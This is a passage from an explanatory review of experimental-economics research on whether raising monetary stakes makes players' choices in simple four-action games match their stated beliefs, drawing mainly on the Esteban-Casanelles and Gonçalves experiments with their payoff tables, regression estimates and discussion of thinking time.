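| Large | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The larger reward pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so their average stays the same.

Among the experiments without belief questions, this one comes closest to showing that higher stakes improve the match. But its evidence relies on beliefs inferred from past play, and people don't always expect their opponents to keep playing as they have. Nyarko and Schotter's students, for instance, followed their stated beliefs much more closely than their opponent's average past play. If choices responded more to past play, it could therefore mean either that players acted more reliably on their beliefs or that they paid more attention to past rounds when forming them.

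### Reviews of incentives in experiments

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared no pay, low pay or high pay for performance in tasks ranging from memory tests to bargaining. The most common result was no change in average performance. Introducing a payment improved performance more often than multiplying an existing payment by 2, 4 or 20.

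This suggests that raising pay from nothing to $0.50 might matter more than raising it from $0.50 to $20. However, Camerer and Hogarth did not choose their studies at random, and they warn that many null results may reflect low statistical power. Counting studies gives equal weight to an experiment that could detect only a 29-point difference and one that could rule out a 5-point difference.

They also found that when higher pay did not change average behaviour, it often reduced the spread. In one experiment, five-person committees chose a point on a plane, and each member earned more the closer it was to their own preferred point. Raising the reward from 1–5 cents to $1–$3 per unit of distance barely changed the average deviation from the point predicted by theory, but made the outcomes much less scattered. In a normal-form game, a similar reduction could come from fewer careless choices,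 which would raise the best-response rate, or from players converging on the same belief, which would not necessarily raise it.

Paying participants does not always reduce the spread of choices. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2026), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people to divide money with someone who had no say in the split. Choices varied less when the money was hypothetical than when a real £1 was at stake.

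Camerer and Hogarth argue that money matters little when a task is so easy that nearly everyone does well already, or so hard that extra effort doesn't help. They also cite an estimate by Vernon Smith and James Walker that one session of practice moves auction bids as far toward equilibrium as a tenfold increase in the reward does.

A more recent review, Gneezy (2026) in *Experimental methods*, also concludes that real payments at ordinary laboratory levels have a relatively small effect in games about sharing money. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Proposers made similar offers when dividing $10 and $100, but an experiment in Northeast India found that responders rejected low offers much less often at very high stakes. Gneezy's explanation is that rejecting an unfair offer costs more as the sum grows. Responders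 already know the offer when they decide, so they don't need to predict the proposer's choice. Choices can therefore change with the stakes because a motive other than money loses influence, without players forming better beliefs or making fewer mistakes.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, combined 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. They corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour results that are statistically significant and agree with expectations. After the correction, the effect of financial incentives was close to zero in field experiments. In laboratory experiments, the average partial correlation between incentives and performance was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14).

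The studies in this analysis measure outcomes such as school grades, work output and performance in games, so the result does not apply directly to the match between beliefs and choices, but it gives a sense of scale. In an experiment that splits people evenly between two stakes, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 7 percentage points in a best-response rate near 50%. By the formula above, an experiment in which each person makes one choice would need about 800 people at each stake to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

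## An experiment that raises stakes and records both choices and beliefs

The experiment that used the 2-Step game appears to be the only one that randomly assigns people to different stakes in normal-form games and records both their choices and their beliefs. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves ran it with 834 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in January 2020 and again with 880 people on Prolific in January 2026. On both websites, people do short tasks for pay. About half the participants played the 2-Step game and the rest played a harder version, the 3-Step game. In each game, more than 400 people had $20 at stake and more than 400 had $0.50. By the earlier formula, groups of this size are enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points.

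Each participant made one paid decision. They first read the instructions, answered a quiz until everything was correct, and played two unpaid practice rounds without learning the results. They then learned how much they and their opponent could win, so the stakes can't have affected how carefully they read the instructions. Only 36 participants left after learning the stakes, 20 with the low stake and 16 with the high one. Participants chose an action and reported a belief at the same time, and the experimenters paid for one of the two at random, which removed any reason to hedge.

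### The 3-Step game

The points in the 3-Step game are as follows.

| Own action | Opponent plays a1 | Opponent plays a2 | Opponent plays a3 | Opponent plays a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| a2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| a3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| a4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The first round of deletion removes only a4. Against the remaining actions, a2 pays 30, 40 and 70 while a3 pays 20, 30 and 40, so the second round removes a3. This leaves the same two-by-two table as in the 2-Step game. To settle on a1, a player must believe that the opponent will avoid a4 and that the opponent expects the player to avoid it too.

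Against an opponent who picks at random, a3 earns 40 points on average, a2 earns 37.5, a1 earns 32.5 and a4 earns 25. A level-1 player therefore plays a3, a level-2 player plays a2, and higher-level players play a1.

Writing b1, b2 and b3 for the stated probabilities of the first three actions, a1 has a higher expected payoff than a2 by

10 × b1 + 30 × b2 − 60 × b3

points. The probabilities can't add up to more than one, so a1 is never the best response for a player who thinks a3 has more than a one in three chance. Someone who expects many level-1 opponents should choose a2, even if they understand perfectly well why a1 is the equilibrium.

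### Changing one player's stake and nothing else

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves drew every opponent from a group in which both sides have the same stake, so that raising a player's stake would not change the opponent's situation. If a player with $0.50 at stake had instead faced one with $20, the first might have expected a more careful opponent and responded to that, and the second might have anticipated the response.

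| Group | Own stake | Opponent's stake | Group the opponent comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low–low | $0.50 | $0.50 | Low–low |
| High–low | $20 | $0.50 | Low–low |
| Low–high | $0.50 | $20 | High–high |
| High–high | $20 | $20 | High–high |

Take one participant from the high–low group and one from the low–low group.

1. Both earn points according to the choice of somebody in the low–low group.
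2. That opponent has $0.50 at stake and faces another member of the low–low group, who also has $0.50 at stake, and so on along the chain.
3. Nobody in the low–low group ever faces a player with $20 at stake, so the opponents have no reason to adapt to one.
4. The two participants therefore face the same opponents and differ only in what they themselves can win.

Any systematic difference between these two groups is an effect of a player's own stakes. Comparing high–high with low–high gives a second estimate of the same effect, against opponents with $20 at stake. Comparing low–high with low–low, or high–high with high–low, gives the effect of the opponent's stakes.

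The matching adapts what Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, call the replacement method. They asked whether people play in a more sophisticated way at higher stakes because they understand the game better or because they expect others to reason further. In *Doctoral Dissertation Research in Economics*, a US National Science Foundation grant description, Dean, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves Dias da Silva proposed a variant in which the same people act as players and as observers. An observer's own prize changes, but the other people have already chosen.

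### Twenty dollars or fifty cents

The stakes were $20 and $0.50 if winners received the prize of $22.00 or $2.50 instead of the $2.00. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves support this reading by writing that points gave the chance of the prize "rather than $2.00". If winners had received both, the stakes would have differed only about ninefold. The reported durations and hourly earnings imply average payments of roughly $9 in 2020 and $7 in 2026, which would fit either arrangement, so the factor of 40 between the stakes depends on that wording.

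A random draw determined whether the choice or the belief report counted. If the two were equally likely to count, the average amount at stake on the choice was $10 or $0.25.

### Choices fit stated beliefs more often

With the low stake, 40–50% of participants chose the best response to their own stated belief, compared with 60–70% with the high stake. Corrected for guessing among four actions, these rates are 20–33% and 47–60%. Most of the earlier studies had corrected rates between 28% and 58%, so raising the stake moved the rate from around the bottom of that range to around the top.

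Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves estimated the effects with a regression of the form

match = β0 + β1 × (own stake is $20) + β2 × (opponent's stake is $20) + controls,

where "match" is 1 for a best response and 0 otherwise, and the controls are characteristics such as age and education. β1 is the change in the best-response rate when a player's own stake rises, averaged over the two kinds of opponent, and β2 is the change when the opponent's stake rises. The table gives both in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

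| | 2-Step game | 3-Step game |
|---|---|---|
| Own stakes | +20.83 (3.44) | +15.77 (3.43) |
| 95% confidence interval | 14.1 to 27.6 | 9.0 to 22.5 |
| Own stakes, corrected for guessing | +27.8 (4.6) | +21.0 (4.6) |
| Opponent's stakes | +5.58 (3.44) | +3.51 (3.39) |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.2 to 12.3 | −3.1 to 10.2 |

The effect of own stakes is very unlikely to be due to chance in either game. It is about five points smaller in the 3-Step game, but the standard error of that difference is also about five points, so the data do not establish that money helps less when the game is harder.

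The opponent's stakes had no statistically significant effect, although the confidence intervals include moderate effects. The average rise across the two games was 4.5 points (standard error about 2.4), which is just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Some of the improvement comes from people avoiding dominated actions, which are not a best response to any belief. Every choice is either a best response to the stated belief, an undominated action that is not a best response, or a dominated action. These three shares add up to 100%, so the published estimates determine how much of the improvement comes from fewer dominated choices and how much from fewer undominated mismatches.

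| Effect of own stakes, in percentage points | 2-Step game | 3-Step game |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in best responses | 20.8 | 15.8 |
| Fall in dominated choices | 13.0 | 5.4 |
| Fall in undominated mismatches | 7.9 | 10.4 |

In the 3-Step game, about two thirds of the improvement can't come from a general wariness of bad actions. Participants must have become better at choosing among actions that each fit some belief, or changed their beliefs in a way that made their choices fit.

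A high best-response rate can also arise if most people's beliefs favour the same action and most people choose it, whether or not each person consults their own belief. If choices and beliefs were unrelated within each group, the best-response rate could be no higher than the share of people choosing the most popular action. With the low stake, that share averages about 39% in the 2-Step game and 40% in the 3-Step game, close to the observed best-response rates of 40–50%. With the high stake, it averages about 53% and 46%, well below the observed 60–70%. People with $20 at stake were therefore clearly following their own beliefs to some extent. Part of the rise in the best-response rate could still reflect convergence on a popular action, because the share choosing the most popular action also rises with the stake.

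### A closer match without equilibrium play

The table below shows how often participants chose each action, with both samples combined.

| Game | Own stake | Opponent's stake | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Step | $20 | $20 | 56.6% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 2-Step | $20 | $0.50 | 49.8% | 35.1% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 2-Step | $0.50 | $20 | 37.3% | 36.4% | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| 2-Step | $0.50 | $0.50 | 31.9% | 39.7% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
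| 3-Step | $20 | $20 | 15.3% | 48.2% | 30.2% | 6.3% |
| 3-Step | $20 | $0.50 | 13.7% | 42.9% | 37.4% | 5.9% |
| 3-Step | $0.50 | $20 | 16.4% | 33.6% | 37.9% | 12.1% |
| 3-Step | $0.50 | $0.50 | 14.2% | 32.4% | 42.7% | 10.8% |

In the 2-Step game, raising players' own stakes increased the share choosing a1, the equilibrium action, by 19.67 percentage points (standard error 3.44). In the 3-Step game, it lowered that share by 1.10 points (standard error 2.46), which is indistinguishable from zero, and people moved to a2 instead. The opponent's stakes had no clear effect on how often people chose the equilibrium action or a dominated one in either game.

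The reason is how many points each action would have earned, on average, against the opponents participants actually faced. These averages follow from the frequencies in the low–low and high–high groups.

| Game | Opponents' stake | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Step | $0.50 | 55.4 | 46.5 | 33.0 | 20.8 |
| 2-Step | $20 | 50.1 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| 3-Step | $0.50 | 33.7 | 48.1 | 37.2 | 25.0 |
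| 3-Step | $20 | 43.5 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 22.8 |

In the 2-Step game, a1 is both the equilibrium action and the objective best response. In the 3-Step game, the objective best response is a2, because so many opponents choose a3 that a1 earns less than a2. Against opponents with $0.50 at stake, a player who switched from a2 to the equilibrium action a1 would lose more than 14 points. The average stated belief also made a2 the best response in all four groups of the 3-Step game. Acting on beliefs more reliably therefore moves players toward equilibrium in the 2-Step game and away from it in the 3-Step game. A researcher who counted only equilibrium choices in the 3-Step game would conclude that money made no difference.

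Earnings improved less than the match between stated beliefs and choices. In the 2-Step game, a higher stake for the player raised the average result by about 4 points, closing roughly a third of the gap to the best possible result against those opponents. In the 3-Step game, it raised the average by about 2 points.

Players' choices became more concentrated when both sides had $20 at stake instead of $0.50. The share choosing the most popular action rose from 40% to 57% in the 2-Step game and from 43% to 48% in the 3-Step game. King's College London's summary of the study for a general audience, *Do higher stakes make for better decisions?* (2026), instead described opponents with higher stakes as harder to predict because their behaviour grew more varied.

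### A low stake worth almost nothing

The size of the effect depends on what the high stake is compared with, and $0.50 gave participants very little reason to think. Against opponents in the low–low group of the 2-Step game, choosing at random earns about 39 points and always choosing a1 earns about 55. With $0.50 at stake, the extra points are worth about 8 cents, or 4 cents after allowing for the chance that the belief report determines payment instead. With $20 at stake, they are worth about $3.30, or $1.65 after the same adjustment.

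People with the low stake earned a little over $2 for around 20 minutes, or about 11 cents a minute. For someone who values their time at that rate, a minute of thought is worth more than a perfect choice could add to their earnings. A sensible person might therefore put in no effort, and the experiment could be closer to a comparison of pay with no pay than of high pay with low pay.

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves argue that their low payment exceeds the average payment per game in related experiments, citing figures of €0.88 and $0.93. That comparison counts the guaranteed $2.00, which gives participants no reason to choose well. The average amount at stake per choice in the low condition was $0.25, between the $0.15 in Nyarko and Schotter's game and the €0.29 in Wolff and Folli's. That is ordinary for this kind of research, where stakes are usually tiny.

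But participants in those experiments made many choices, so they had much more money at stake over the whole session than the payment for a single choice suggests. Someone who would not think hard for one payment of 25 cents might do so for sixty payments of 15 cents, especially since the same reasoning applies in every round.

With only two stake levels, the experiment can't show where between $0.50 and $20 the improvement happens. It might be nearly complete at $2, or it might require more than $10. Pulford and colleagues found no detectable effect from a fivefold increase, but that increase lies inside this interval, so their result is compatible with an effect that requires larger sums.

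Much larger stakes might not help further. In Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, *Cognitive Biases* (2023), 1,236 college students in Nairobi worked on reasoning problems for no pay, ordinary laboratory pay or very large sums. The very large sums made them spend 40% longer on the problems but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. The paper's summary does not report a decline, although Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves cite the experiment as evidence that extreme pay can worsen performance. The problems involved no opponent, so the results are only a loose guide to what would happen in a game.

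### Instructions to maximise, and a second sample

The instructions told participants that the payment rule rewarded choosing the action with the most expected points given their beliefs. In effect, the experimenters advised people to do what the experiment measured. Everybody read this before learning their stake, so the advice alone can't have produced a difference between the groups. But people with $20 at stake had more reason to take it seriously. Some of the effect of higher stakes may therefore come from people following good advice more closely when it pays, and the effect might be smaller among people who have to work out for themselves that choices should follow from beliefs. The advice could also have reduced the effect by improving the match among people with $0.50 at stake, leaving less room for money to help.

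Another worry is that participants guess what the experimenters hope to find. Someone who sees a $22 prize emphasised on the screen might infer that they should look careful. At a journal editor's suggestion, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves changed the 2026 sample's instructions, simplifying them and making the stakes less prominent, and also made the stakes less prominent on the decision screens. If the emphasis had caused the effect, the effect should have been smaller in this sample.

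| Effect of own stakes on the best-response rate | 2-Step game | 3-Step game |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 2020 | +21.4 points | +14.9 points |
| Prolific, 2026 | +20.5 points | +16.7 points |

The effects barely changed in either game between the two samples, which were six years apart. The differences between the samples have standard errors of almost 7 points, however, so a moderate change could have gone undetected. Because the website, the year and the presentation all changed together, a difference between the participants could also, in principle, have offset a smaller effect of presentation.

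The finding was also public well before the second sample. Gonçalves reported in a 2021 dissertation, *Uncertainty and Complexity*, that higher stakes made people more likely to best-respond to their beliefs in games of this type. *The Effects of Incentives on Choices and Beliefs in Games* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2023) also reported higher best-response rates. The 2026 sample therefore tested a known claim, which left less room to pick out a favourable result after seeing the data.

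Some other results differ more between the samples:

- In the 3-Step game, a higher own stake lowered the share choosing a1 by 6.1 points on MTurk and raised it by 3.6 on Prolific. The average effect near zero combines these two.
- Dominated choices in the 3-Step game fell by 9.1 points on MTurk but by only 1.8 on Prolific. Nearly all of the Prolific improvement in this game therefore came from people choosing better among undominated actions.
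- In the 2-Step game, raising the opponent's stake changed the best-response rate by −1.1 points on MTurk and by about +12 on Prolific. The difference is on the border of statistical significance.

The last result may be due to chance, since there are many such comparisons, but it could also be real. A player who expects a careful opponent to avoid a4 sees a wider payoff gap between a1 and a2, which makes the right choice easier even if the player's own prize stays the same.

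### Answering both questions at once

Participants chose an action and reported a belief at the same time. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves picked this arrangement because Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's data suggest that it reduces mismatches between the two. People can't forget or revise their view of the opponent between tasks, but they can pick an action first and then fill in probabilities that justify it.

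Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because people with $20 at stake may try harder to give answers that fit together. The scoring rule rewards only accuracy, so they would gain no money by doing this, but they would lose little. But their reported beliefs were also somewhat more accurate than those of people with the lower stake, which wouldn't happen if they were only justifying their choices. Asking some people for beliefs first and others for actions first, at both stakes, would show whether the effect depends on answering both questions together.

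The experimenters also seem to have used the same prize for both tasks, so the higher stake meant $20 for an accurate report as well as for a good choice. More careful reports may therefore explain part of the better match, though how much is unknown. They can't explain all of it, because the choices also changed. a1 became about 20 points more common in the 2-Step game, and a2 about 13 points more common in the 3-Step game.

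A larger prize might also strengthen the pull towards the middle that Danz and colleagues found in reports under the binarised rule, which would probably have lowered the best-response rate. If someone's report is pulled all the way to 25% for each action, the best response to it appears to be a2 in the 2-Step game and a3 in the 3-Step game, while people with the higher stake were moving towards a1 and a2 respectively. This distortion would therefore hide part of the effect of money rather than create it.

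### Confusion and disappointment

The higher stake may have only prompted participants who had misunderstood the rules to work them out. The typical participant spent nine minutes on the instructions and made two mistakes in the quiz before getting everything right. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves repeated their analysis with the number of quiz mistakes included. Among people who made none, the higher stake raised the best-response rate by 19.6 percentage points in the 2-Step game and 18.3 in the 3-Step game, with standard errors of just under 4 points. Each additional mistake changed the effect by less than a point in either game, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The quiz came before the stakes, so they could not have influenced the number of mistakes.

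Low stakes might also cause disappointment. Someone who learns that they can win an extra $0.50 while their opponent can win an extra $20 may feel cheated and click at random. The gap between high and low stakes would then arise because low stakes make play worse, rather than because high stakes make it better. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves reply that disappointment should make play worse in the low–high group than in the low–low group, where nobody's opponent is better off. If anything, play was slightly better. In the 2-Step game, 37.3% of the low–high group chose a1 and 26.3% chose a dominated action, compared with 31.9% and 28.4% of the low–low group.

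The effect also appears without the low–high group. Against opponents with $0.50 at stake, a higher own stake raised the best-response rate by 20.5 percentage points in the 2-Step game and 12.4 in the 3-Step game, with standard errors of about 5 points. This doesn't rule out disappointment as an explanation, because anyone who knew about the $22 prize could be disappointed to get the small one. But such participants were hardly more likely to leave the experiment than those with the large prize, and the choices of those who stayed still matched their beliefs more often than random choices would.

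The matching also means that choices in the high–low and low–high groups affect only the chooser's own earnings, because nobody draws an opponent from those groups. Choices in the other two groups affect someone else's earnings too, so a generous person might give up points. Suppose this lowers the best-response rate in those two groups by d. Comparing high–low with low–low then overstates the effect of own stakes by d, while comparing high–high with low–high understates it by d. If generosity mattered much, the first comparison would give the larger effect, but it gives the smaller one in both games: 20.5 percentage points against 21.2 in the 2-Step game, and 12.4 against 18.9 in the 3-Step game. Averaging the two comparisons cancels d in any case.

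## Evidence on why the match improves: thinking time, sharper beliefs, fewer mistakes

Raising a player's own stake from $0.50 to $20 increased the best-response rate by 21 percentage points in the 2-Step game and 16 percentage points in the 3-Step game. The higher stake could have done this by reducing mistakes, by changing beliefs so that mistakes became easier to avoid, or by leading people to make their stated beliefs and choices consistent.

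Take a player of the 2-Step game who has $0.50 at stake, states the belief 30%, 35%, 20% and 15%, and chooses a2, which is 5 points worse than a1 under that belief. With $20 at stake, the same player might do any of the following:

- Keep the belief, compare the actions more carefully and choose a1.
- Think about the opponent's payoffs and move ten percentage points from a4 to a2. Action a1 is then 15 points ahead instead of 5, and even a careless player will probably choose it.
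- Stick with a2, notice that it only makes sense if a4 is fairly likely, and raise the reported probability of a4 to 25% at the expense of a1. Action a2 is then the best response by 3 points.

Each of these turns a mismatch into a match, but a player who only changes the report plays the game no better than before.

### What higher stakes did to beliefs

The table below gives the average belief that Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves report for each group. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows the best response's lead in points over the next-best action. This is the lead of a1 over a2 in the 2-Step game and of a2 over a3 in the 3-Step game.

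| Game | Own stake | Opponent's stake | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Step | $20 | $20 | 34.0% | 36.1% | 17.5% | 12.4% | 7.3 |
| 2-Step | $20 | $0.50 | 30.5% | 34.7% | 19.9% | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| 2-Step | $0.50 | $20 | 28.4% | 32.9% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 2.9 |
| 2-Step | $0.50 | $0.50 | 27.1% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 17.8% | 2.0 |
| 3-Step | $20 | $20 | 20.4% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 14.7% | 6.7 |
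| 3-Step | $20 | $0.50 | 21.5% | 26.8% | 33.4% | 18.4% | 3.8 |
| 3-Step | $0.50 | $20 | 22.7% | 28.0% | 30.6% | 18.8% | 3.0 |
| 3-Step | $0.50 | $0.50 | 22.8% | 26.8% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 2.9 |

When people had more at stake themselves, the probability they gave to their opponents choosing dominated actions fell by 7.7 percentage points in the 2-Step game (standard error 1.3) and by 2.5 points in the 3-Step game (standard error 0.8). The probability they gave to a1 rose by 4.7 points in the 2-Step game but did not rise in the 3-Step game, where they shifted probability to a2 and a3 instead.

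Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also measured how far each belief was from 25% on every action by adding the four absolute differences. A belief of 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% scores 30. Raising a player's own stake increased the score by 7.4 in the 2-Step game (standard error 2.4) and by 3.8 in the 3-Step game (standard error 2.1), though the 3-Step increase could be due to chance.

These changes generally made the best response stand out more. However, the leads in the table are averages that include negative values for people whose beliefs favour the other action, so they don't show how large a payoff gap the typical participant faced.

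Beliefs also became more accurate when subjects' own stakes were higher. The average error in the probability they assigned to dominated actions fell by 5.4 percentage points in the 2-Step game and 1.8 in the 3-Step game. The error for a1 fell by 1.8 points in the 2-Step game but did not clearly change in the 3-Step game.

This gain doesn't rule out that people adjusted their reports to justify their choices. In every group of the 2-Step game, the average belief overstated the probability of a4, so anyone who lowered that probability to make a1 look right would usually have made their report more accurate too.

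People predicted opponents less accurately when those opponents had $20 at stake. In the 2-Step game, their average error about a1 was 16.4 percentage points larger. This seems to be mainly because people underestimate how much money changes what others do. The share choosing a1 was 31.9% when both sides had $0.50 at stake and 56.6% when both had $20, but people expected it to be only about 2 points higher. Someone who stated 25% for every action would have been wrong about a1 by 7 points at $0.50 and by 32 points at $20. Most people's beliefs still resembled near-random play, so they were less accurate about high-stakes opponents, who had moved away from it.

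### Fewer mistakes or wider payoff gaps

In every group, participants chose an action more often the higher its expected payoff ranked under their own stated beliefs, so worse mistakes were rarer. Raising participants' own stakes shifted their choices towards higher-ranked actions. This pattern does not hold when actions are ranked by what they would have earned against actual opponents. For example, when both sides of the 3-Step game had $0.50 at stake, a2 would have earned the most, but participants chose a3 most often.

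Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves fitted the logit rule to the groups in which both sides had the same stake. They calculated expected payoffs once from opponents' actual choice frequencies and once from stated beliefs. The estimated payoff sensitivity λ was higher at the higher stake in both cases. The mean squared error in predicting how often participants chose each action was more than 40% lower with stated beliefs than with actual frequencies. Some of this advantage could come from participants adjusting their stated beliefs to fit their choices.

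The paper does not report the values of λ, but best-response rates allow a rough estimate. Under the example belief of 30%, 35%, 20% and 15%, the logit rule produces a best-response rate of 45%, typical of the low stake, if λ is about 0.06 per point, and 65%, typical of the high stake, if λ is about 0.15. Sensitivity per point would then be about 2.5 times as high at the high stake, although each point was worth 40 times as much.

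If sensitivity per dollar had stayed the same, people with $20 at stake would have chosen the best response almost every time. In the experiment by McKelvey and colleagues, quadrupling the payoffs multiplied their influence on choices by only about 1.5. At that rate, a fortyfold increase would multiply it by about 2.8, close to the rough estimate here. Both results suggest that many errors grow with the payoffs, as slips in adding up points would, and that people take only somewhat more care to avoid them when more is at stake.

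The same illustrative values of λ show why the rise in the best-response rate cannot be split in a unique way into fewer mistakes and sharper beliefs. The next table applies the logit rule to the average beliefs that people held in the 2-Step game when their opponents had $0.50 at stake. Among these people, the average belief of those with $20 of their own at stake is almost exactly the example belief.

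| Belief | Best-response rate if λ is 0.06 | Best-response rate if λ is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief of people with $0.50 at stake | 41% | 55% |
| Average belief of people with $20 at stake | 45% | 65% |

Changing only the belief adds about 4 percentage points, and changing only λ adds about 13. Changing both adds 24, because a wider payoff gap helps more when people respond more strongly to it. Sharper beliefs therefore contribute 4 points if they change before λ and about 10 if they change after it. The rise from 41% to 65% is not enough on its own to show that both changed.

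If the logit formula describes choices correctly, estimating λ from stated beliefs should isolate the reduction in mistakes, because it accounts for each person's payoff gaps. But if people ignore small gaps and respond strongly to larger ones, wider gaps can look like greater sensitivity.

Careless reports can also make choices look less sensitive to payoffs than they are. If people with $0.50 at stake enter rough probabilities, the payoff gaps calculated from those probabilities are partly wrong. More careful reporting at $20 would then raise the estimate of λ even if people chose exactly as before.

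A comparison at equal payoff gaps would depend less on the formula. A researcher could take everyone whose stated belief puts the best action 4 to 6 points ahead of the next-best, compare their best-response rates at $20 and $0.50, and repeat this for other ranges. Averaging the differences across ranges, with the same weights for both stakes, would show how much of the improvement remains when the gaps are similar. With four actions, the gaps to the third-best and fourth-best actions should be similar too.

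Even this comparison would be imperfect because people's gaps depend on their beliefs, which depend on their stakes. Someone who works out a sharp belief for $0.50 may be unusually careful, which would make the low-stakes group look better than it should. An experimenter could avoid this by having a computer play the opponent's part with probabilities that everyone knows. The stakes could then affect choices only through how well people act on those probabilities.

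In the existing data, the clearest sign of fewer mistakes comes from people in the 3-Step game whose opponents had $0.50 at stake. Having a higher stake themselves hardly changed their average belief. The probability they gave to the dominated action fell by 0.7 percentage points (standard error 1.2), and their distance from a uniform belief rose by 0.9 (3.1). Yet their best-response rate rose by 12.4 points (5.0). Sharper beliefs are unlikely to explain most of that rise, so the main cause is probably fewer mistakes or a greater effort to make stated beliefs and choices agree.

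### More time spent thinking

People with $20 at stake also took longer. Average response times were between 82 and 114 seconds in the four high-stake groups and between 55 and 70 seconds in the four low-stake groups. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves estimate that a higher own stake raised the logarithm of response time by 0.38 in the 2-Step game and by almost as much (0.37) in the harder game, an increase of about 45%. If the stakes rose fortyfold, the *elasticity* of response time, roughly its percentage change for each 1% change in the stake, is

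0.38 / ln(40) ≈ 0.10.

At this rate, doubling the stake increases thinking time by about 7%. If winners kept the $2.00 in addition to the prize, the stakes rose only about ninefold, and the elasticity is about 0.17.

Among participants with the same stakes and similar characteristics, those who took twice as long had an objective best-response rate about 11 percentage points higher in the 2-Step game and 8 points higher in the 3-Step game. In the 3-Step game, they also chose a2 about 9 points more often and thought a3 about 3 points more likely. These differences in choices and beliefs are consistent with each other, since a2 is the best response to a3.

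When Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves took response time into account, the estimated effect of own stakes on objective best responses fell from 19.7 to 13.8 percentage points in the 2-Step game and from 12.8 to 8.7 in the 3-Step game. If slower decisions caused better play, longer thinking would account for roughly 30% of the effect. Mental effort as a whole could account for more, since people can also concentrate harder without taking longer.

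Comparing the two samples also suggests that longer thinking time explains only part of the improvement. In the 2-Step game, the higher stake lengthened decisions by about 60% on MTurk and 31% on Prolific, yet it raised the best-response rate by about 21 percentage points on both. However, the difference in timing is only borderline statistically significant.

Slower decisions may not cause better play, because careful people may both take longer and choose well. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, cite a finding that players who thought longer on average won more rounds of a repeated *beauty contest*, a game in which players name numbers and the one closest to a given fraction of the average wins. But Gill and Prowse found that a player who takes longer than she usually does in a given situation wins less often and earns less. Unusually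 long thought may be a sign of confusion.

Time limits give more direct evidence, because the experimenter controls how long people can think. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier cite an experiment by Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang with three-action games. Time pressure pushed people towards simpler rules and made level-1 play more common. This supports the idea that thinking time affects how people reason, but it does not show that more time makes choices fit stated beliefs.

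### Whether money buys more thought elsewhere

Money seems to affect thinking time less when there is no opponent to think about. In *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, Pulford and colleagues cite Moffatt's estimate from risky choices that the elasticity of decision time with respect to payoffs is 0.028, so doubling the payoffs would lengthen decisions by about 2%. Doubling the complexity of the task would lengthen them by almost 40%. A fortyfold increase in payoffs would add only about 11%, compared with 45% in the 2-Step and 3-Step games.

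Pulford and colleagues use Moffatt's estimate to explain why payoffs five times as large did not change choices in their games. With an elasticity of 0.028, people would have thought only about 5% longer. With the elasticity of 0.10 from the 2-Step and 3-Step games, they would have thought about 17% longer, which might still be too little to change many choices.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier found that higher payoffs can even speed up decisions. They had 128 students in Cologne play versions of the 11–20 game in which each player chose one of ten boxes in a row. The rightmost box paid a sure 20 points and the others paid less, but choosing the box just to the left of the opponent's earned a bonus. Someone who starts from the rightmost box therefore moves one box left with each step of reasoning. The sure payments fell steadily from right to left in the baseline version, while every box except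 the rightmost paid the same sure amount in the flat version.

Raising the bonus from 20 to 40 points, or from €0.50 to €1.00, led students to choose boxes further to the left. The average number of steps rose from 1.51 to 1.71 in the baseline version and from 1.46 to 1.58 in the flat version. Yet students decided 2.4 seconds faster in the baseline version and 1.9 seconds more slowly in the flat version. Decisions took about ten seconds on average in both versions.

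Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier explain this by noting that people choose faster when one option is clearly better. A larger bonus may lead people to take more steps of reasoning but spend less time on each, so total thinking time can rise or fall. If the same is true of the 2-Step game, a player with $20 at stake could reason further than the extra seconds suggest.

A larger bonus changes relative incentives because it makes outguessing the opponent more attractive compared with taking a sure payment. But the students also played versions with larger differences between the boxes, which allows a pure comparison of stakes. Doubling every payoff in the version with small differences and the small bonus, then subtracting 20 points, gives exactly the version with large differences and the large bonus.

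Each student played all four combinations, so adding the separate effects of the bonus and the differences gives the effect of doubling the stakes.

| Effect of doubling the stakes | Baseline version | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| Decision time | −3.3 seconds | +3.8 seconds |

Doubling the stakes therefore did not lead students to reason further in either version. This is weak evidence against an effect of stakes in general, because in the baseline version a choice could change earnings by at most €0.70 before the doubling and only €1.40 after it. The numbers on the boxes also changed, which may have made the rightmost box more tempting. In the 2-Step experiment, by contrast, everyone saw the same table of points.

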